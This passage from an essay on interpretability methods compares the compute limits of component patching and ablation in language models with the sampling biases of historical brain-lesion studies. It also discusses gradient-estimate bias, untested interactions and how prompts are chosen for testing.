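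Testing every combination of those 11 heads would take only 2,048 runs per prompt pair. But researchers already had reason to expect interactions among these heads, just as the neuron pairs in *Perturbation Probing* came from neurons already known to matter. Neither kind of sample shows how often components with no visible effect individually matter in combination.

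## Whether limited computing resembles the sampling limits of historical experiments

Neuroscientists have also drawn conclusions from the parts of a brain that they could reach or already suspected. Some assigned functions to the wrong place, and others decided that functions had no particular place. Whether researchers with limited computing are likely to repeat these mistakes depends on what caused them. Enlarging a sample makes it more reliable if the only problem was its size, but it can still mislead if it favours certain cases.

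### What earlier experimenters left out

In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and watched what the survivors could still do. Pigeons without a cerebellum could no longer coordinate their movements. When he cut away the cerebral lobes slice by slice, perception, memory and will seemed to fade together, so he concluded that these functions belonged to the lobes as a whole. But his cuts were large compared with the areas that later researchers distinguished, and he observed behaviour only coarsely. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig found that electrically stimulating particular points on a dog's cortex moved particular muscles, strong evidence for specialized areas.

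A century after Flourens, the American psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed different amounts of cortex, in different places, in rats that he tested in mazes. He reported in 1929 that a rat's errors depended on how much cortex it had lost and hardly at all on where. Lashley sampled lesions widely but relied on few tasks. Critics replied that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements, so a small lesion anywhere leaves it able to use most of these cues, while a large one disrupts several. Lashley's results could therefore look much the same even if every area were specialized.

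Researchers can't remove parts of people's brains to see what happens, so most human evidence comes from strokes, injuries and necessary operations. The patient H.M. could not form new memories after surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, and researchers inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls such studies only quasi-experimental, because a patient may have had other problems before the lesion, such as an unnoticed stroke.

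Larger samples have corrected some early conclusions. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, early localization studies relied on individual patients, while modern ones often include hundreds. Amnesia can also follow some lesions outside the hippocampus. A study of nearly 500 stroke patients linked language deficits to damage at specific places in the right hemisphere, although researchers had long associated language with the left.

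### Why more patients did not correct the map

Strokes damage the brain where a blocked vessel cuts off its blood supply, so areas that share a vessel tend to be damaged together. Suppose a function depends on area A, and damage to either half of A abolishes it. Area B plays no part in the function but lies next to the vessel that supplies both halves of A. Of 20 patients who have lost the function, ten have damage to one half of A, ten have damage to the other, and all 20 have damage to B. Another 20 patients, with lesions elsewhere, are unimpaired. A researcher who examines B and each half of A separately will find that damage to B has the strongest association with losing the function.

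Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, tested how much this matters in practice using scans of 581 stroke patients. They divided the brain into small cubes called voxels, chose one, and pretended that some function depended on that voxel alone, so that a patient counted as impaired if the lesion included it. They then ran the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately, and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the area the analysis identified. They did this for 90,469 voxels.

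The average error in locating a function was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place it in a different lobe. The errors followed the branches of the blood vessels, and many functions of the cortex appeared to lie in the white matter beneath it. In a more realistic version, a function failed 90 per cent of the time when a lesion destroyed at least a fifth of a whole brain area, and the average error was 15.9 millimetres.

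Repeating such a study on new stroke patients would reproduce the error, because their blood vessels branch in the same way. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* attributes the error to bias rather than noise, and concludes that repetition only reinforces it. Replying to critics in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) stressed that the main problem is the structure of the lesions, not the complexity of the brain's functions. The simulation supports this view, since it misplaced even functions that depended on a single voxel.

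The standard analysis can also mislocate a function that depends on more than one site. Researchers disagree about which damage causes visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either of two proposed areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. The standard analysis placed the deficit mostly outside both areas, in a part of the temporal lobe where an earlier study of real patients had located neglect. The earlier study could have made the same error, although the simulation does not prove that it did.

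Analysing all the voxels together worked better. Mah and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the deficit from a patient's whole pattern of damage, and the voxels it weighted most heavily were in the two correct areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* reached a similar result with four methods, including the Shapley analysis of combined lesions. The methods that considered one site at a time found substantial contributions from several areas even when the simulated function depended on only one. But if every stroke either damages or spares two voxels together, no analysis can separate their effects, and someone would have to damage one without the other to do so.

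### One test per neuron

Experimenters who can silence any neuron they choose are still limited by time, though not by blood supply. Ramaswamy compared the number of neurons in nine kinds of animal, from the worm *C. elegans* to the elephant, with the number of seconds each lives. He assumed one experiment per second with no gaps, which is far faster than any real laboratory works. Even so, most of the animals have more neurons than seconds of life.

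If testing one neuron took a second, an 80-year life would allow 2.5 billion tests, or one for every 40 of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Shortening each test to a tenth of a second would still leave three quarters of the neurons untested. *C. elegans* is an exception because it has only 302 neurons. At one second per test, testing each neuron would take five minutes and testing all pairs about 13 hours. Testing all triples would take 53 days, which is longer than the worm's lifespan of two or three weeks.

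The closest equivalent in a network is to ablate a neuron at every position in the text at once. At one run per second, a sweep of this kind over Chinchilla's 2.6 million MLP neurons would take a month. Testing each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 85 years, or about a human lifetime. (Ramaswamy mentions a similar complication in brains, where a neuron may matter at one moment of a behaviour and not at another.)

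Limited computing stops resembling the sampling limits of historical experiments when researchers add computers. A thousand identical copies of Chinchilla could finish the 85-year sweep in a month. An experimenter could not divide the work among a thousand mice in the same way, because their brains differ. Copies help much less with testing combinations of neurons. Testing Chinchilla's 3.4 trillion pairs on a thousand copies would take more than a century, even with each neuron treated as a single component at all positions.

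### How the two limits compare

| | Experiments on brains | Interventions on networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction tested | In most animals, less than one test per neuron in a lifetime | Every attention head easily, every neuron at high cost, and almost none of the larger combinations |
| What selects the cases | Blood supply, injury, surgical access and the experimenter's expectations | The budget, the gradient estimates and the researcher's expectations |
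| Repeating and undoing a test | Lesions are permanent, and an animal changes between reversible tests | Researchers can restore the network and repeat the run exactly |
| Untested cases | Researchers rarely have a complete list and can't sample human lesions at random | Researchers can list every component and choose at random, but this is harder for prompts |
| Direction of errors | Errors in stroke studies follow the blood vessels | Some errors scatter and others consistently understate certain components |

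The fraction of cases tested is a poor predictor of how far researchers will be misled. Mah and colleagues had lesion data on over 90,000 voxels and still misplaced functions, while a pollster can estimate a country's opinion from a tiny, randomly chosen fraction of its people. How the cases are selected therefore matters more. Networks have a partial advantage here, because researchers can patch one component without also changing its neighbours, whereas a blocked blood vessel damages neighbouring parts of the brain together.

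Expectations can bias experiments on both brains and neural networks. Ramaswamy notes that accounts of short-term memory in certain tasks had largely focused on the prefrontal cortex, until experiments found that animals also needed the cerebellum. Other experiments showed that some learned movements do not require the motor cortex. Interpretability researchers may make similar mistakes when they test attention heads and leave out MLP neurons. They usually do this because there are far fewer heads to test, which is not evidence that the neurons matter less.

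The researcher can correct such a choice later on the same network. In the example with areas A and B, a single test that disabled only B would show that B was irrelevant. Researchers can run the equivalent test on any network component they suspect is irrelevant, whereas someone studying strokes has to wait for a patient with the right lesion.

Using real patching to check only the components that gradient estimates rank highest corrects overestimates but misses underestimates, even if the two are equally common. Suppose a network has ten important components, and a gradient-based ranking puts eight of them in the top ten along with two that do nothing. Patching the top ten reveals the two that do nothing, but the researcher never tests the other two important components and so reports only eight. The behaviour then seems to depend on fewer parts than it really does, as it does when an experimenter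 can reach only some of the parts.

### Discovery as a search with limited resources

Long before large language models existed, Bechtel and Richardson described scientific discovery as a search through possible explanations by people with limited memory, attention and patience. *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, the opening chapter of their book *Discovering Complexity*, compares this search to chess. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and 60 moves in a game, there are about 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, so players use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose a few to consider. Scientists also use heuristics to narrow their search, and localization is one of them.

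Interactions made some biological problems grow exponentially as well. Bechtel and Richardson cite the geneticist Richard Lewontin's example of predicting a population's genetic make-up. With two variants of a gene at each of ten sites, the prediction requires ten numbers if the sites are independent, but 1,023 if variants at different sites tend to be inherited together. Geneticists who assumed independence made the problem manageable but risked leaving out something important. Similarly, testing each component of a neural network once keeps the work manageable but risks missing interactions between components.

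Computing also limited Mah and colleagues, who simulated only two pairs of brain areas because they considered it intractable to cover all the combinations that might support a function. Limited computing was therefore already an obstacle in neuroscience, but it was one among many. In artificial neural networks, it is often the main obstacle to running the tests.

Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, observes that scientists use heuristics because they need less computation, memory or other resources than methods that guarantee a correct solution. But he argues that the resulting errors are "not random, but systematically biased". A heuristic tends to fail in certain kinds of cases, and often in a particular direction. Bechtel and Richardson explain that a heuristic saves work by assuming that the problem has a simple form, so it fails in exactly those cases where the assumption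 is false.

Wimsatt adds that a heuristic often replaces the original problem with an easier one, and that scientists may then forget the difference. Early students of heredity wanted to know both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop. Geneticists explained inheritance in detail by tracing genes to chromosomes, but this did not explain development. Similarly, researchers who want to know how a network performs a task may instead measure how much its output changes when they patch one component at a time, which answers a narrower question even if the measurements are exact.

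Wimsatt was writing about biology, but his account of where the biases come from also applies to circuits. Scientists draw a boundary around the system they want to explain and simplify what lies outside it more than what lies inside. In a circuit study, the boundary separates the chosen components from the rest of the network. Researchers examine the chosen components closely and often hold everything else at its average value or its value on another prompt. But components outside the boundary can matter. In GPT-2 small, heads outside the circuit for choosing the right name changed from helpful to harmful when researchers replaced the circuit's outputs. Wimsatt suggests redrawing the boundary and comparing the results, which is much easier in a network than in an organism because it only requires more runs.

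Agreement between studies does not help if they share a bias. A review of Wimsatt's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a case from evolutionary biology, where several mathematical models indicated that natural selection does not act on whole groups of organisms. The models all made the simplifying assumption that migrants from different groups mix together and form new groups at random, which virtually guaranteed the result. Similarly, a component that several gradient-based methods rank as unimportant may still be important, because the methods can fail for the same reason. Agreement between a gradient estimate and an ablation is better evidence, since the ablation does not depend on the gradient.

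Wimsatt points out that systematic errors have an advantage over random ones because people who understand a heuristic can predict when it will fail and sometimes repair it. Kramár and colleagues did both when they traced false negatives to saturation and cancellation and designed a remedy for each. Stroke researchers needed far longer to measure the bias in their method, partly because they had no independent way to determine where a function was located.

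No amount of testing would have corrected some historical errors. Bechtel and Richardson repeat a warning from the psychologist Richard Gregory that removing a resistor from a radio may make it hum, which does not mean that the resistor's function is to suppress hums. An experimenter who draws that conclusion has found a real effect but misunderstood it. Bechtel and Richardson recommend disrupting the system in several different ways and then explaining how the parts work together. Extra computing helps researchers run more disruptions but does little to help them explain how the parts work together.

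### What the untested components might contain

The best argument against the resemblance is that researchers studying a neural network know which components they have not tested. They can sample those components at random and, if effects are roughly additive, put a limit on the largest effect they have missed. Researchers studying stroke patients cannot choose where the lesions occur, so their patients are not a random sample of possible brain lesions.

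Random selection can make up for partial access even when each sample is small. Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings*, trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's output while simulating recordings of only some of the neurons in a layer at a time. Predictions were poor when they recorded one small, fixed set of neurons, but nearly as good as with the whole layer when they recorded many random sets in turn, although the total amount of data was about the same. Ten random sets, each containing about 20 per cent of the neurons, were enough to achieve this.

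The fixed set is like the neurons available to a historical experimenter who could reach only one part of a brain, and the random sets are like those available to a researcher who can select from anywhere in a network. But Arani and colleagues recorded activity and did not intervene. Several neurons may carry the same information, so a sample can predict the output without containing the neurons that cause it. Their networks were also much smaller than current ones. The experiment therefore supports choosing neurons at random, but it provides little evidence about how many interventions studying a language model would require.

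Random sampling is also much weaker evidence about combinations. Suppose a researcher tests 3,000 random pairs of Chinchilla's neuron components and finds no interactions. As with single components, about 0.1 per cent of the pairs could still be exceptions. Each component belongs to 2.7 billion pairs, so on average it could interact with 2.7 million others. For larger combinations, even more interactions could go unnoticed. A researcher who can describe the untested cases precisely and sample them fairly may therefore still have little idea whether a rare interaction among them causes the behaviour.

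Limited computing therefore resembles the sampling limits of historical experiments more closely for combinations of components than for single components. Researchers can still test any specific interaction that a critic names, whereas Lashley could not go back to a rat and disable only certain senses.

### Gradient estimates as a biased instrument

Gradient methods do not fit easily on either side of this argument, because they give an estimate for every component but some of the estimates are badly wrong. The results above suggest a third answer, though this is an inference that none of these researchers has published. Relying on gradients is more like measuring everything with a biased instrument than like taking a small sample.

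Averaging over more prompts doesn't correct the error caused by saturation, so a key that always receives nearly all of a head's attention stays underestimated. Similarly, if a clinic weighs every patient on a scale that can't show more than 100 kilograms, the heaviest patients appear lighter than they are, and neither weighing them again nor adding more patients would help. The clinic has to find out when the scale fails and use a different one in those cases. Cancellation behaves more like ordinary noise, since averaging reduces it.

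The standard analysis in the stroke studies made errors because it treated each voxel as if damage to it were independent of damage elsewhere. A small sample explains these errors less well, since the analysis used more patients than most studies have and produced a result for each of the 90,469 voxels. The stroke method fails because of blood vessels, and the neural network method fails because of the way a network responds to changes. In both cases, a map that covers every part makes the analysis seem more complete than it is.

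A biased instrument can be useful if its users know how to correct it. Mah and colleagues considered shifting each location back by the average error they had measured there. They rejected this because the correction would be valid only if each function depended on a single small site, which is implausible. Corrections to gradient estimates have a similar weakness. For example, Zhang and colleagues learned a correction for each attention head that helped on factual prompts but made one model's estimates worse on the name task.

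Unlike stroke researchers, network researchers can always measure the true effect of patching one component by running a forward pass. Mah and colleagues had to invent the true locations of functions, because nobody has an independent record of where they are in a real brain. A network researcher can check estimated effects against measured ones in a random sample of components. If the estimates are wrong for 5 per cent of a random sample of low-ranked components, the researcher knows roughly how common such errors are among the rest, though the sample could still miss a few very large errors.

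### Prompts as a sample

Researchers can test only some of the possible prompts, however thoroughly they test the components. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10⁷⁰ sequences of 15 tokens. A gradient can provide estimates for all components, but no method does this for all prompts. Researchers therefore have to sample prompts, which raises the same questions as in historical experiments about who chose the sample and how.

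Random sampling is harder for prompts than for components because there is no obvious population to draw from. A random sequence of tokens is almost always nonsense. Researchers could draw from web pages, users' questions or sentences written for the experiment, and each choice could give different results. If a head has no effect on any of 120 prompts drawn at random from users' questions, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it affects no more than about 2.5 per cent of such questions. In a model that answers a million of them a day, the head could still affect up to about 25,000 answers a day. The result also provides no information about other kinds of text.

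Most circuit studies use templates rather than random prompts, because templates keep the behaviour clear and make contrasting prompts easy to build. But a template can link two features of a prompt, much as a shared blood vessel can cause a stroke to damage two brain regions together. Suppose every prompt names two people and then repeats the second name, as the sentence about Mary and John does. The right answer is always both the first name and the only name that isn't repeated, so a head that copies the first name and a head that copies the unrepeated name will behave identically. Patching will correctly show that either head affects the answer, but the researcher may give it the wrong function. Reversing the order of the first two names in a few prompts would reveal the mistake, but adding a thousand more prompts from the same template would not.

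This makes the error easier to correct than its counterpart in stroke studies, but only for someone who has noticed the link between the two properties. Researchers can't list every property their prompts happen to share. The choice of contrasting prompt can also hide components, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found with the induction heads in GPT-2 small, and researchers who used only one kind of contrast would have no sign that anything was missing.

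The recent paper *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* examines whether a model uses a consistent circuit across different inputs, and connects that consistency with how well the model generalizes. If the circuit changes from one group of prompts to the next, an average over all the prompts may describe a mechanism that the model never uses as a whole. To detect this, researchers would have to compare circuits between groups of prompts rather than test more components, and each new group adds to the computation.

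With a fixed computing budget, testing more components on each prompt means testing fewer prompts. A researcher with 14,400 patched runs on GPT-2 small could test all 144 heads on each of 100 prompt pairs, or a different random selection of 12 heads on each of 1,200 pairs. In the second design, each head would still receive about 100 tests, but the study would include 12 times as many prompts, so the researcher would be more likely to notice an unusual group of them. Comparisons between heads would be less precise, because each head would be tested on different prompts, and the researcher could not reconstruct a full circuit for any single prompt.
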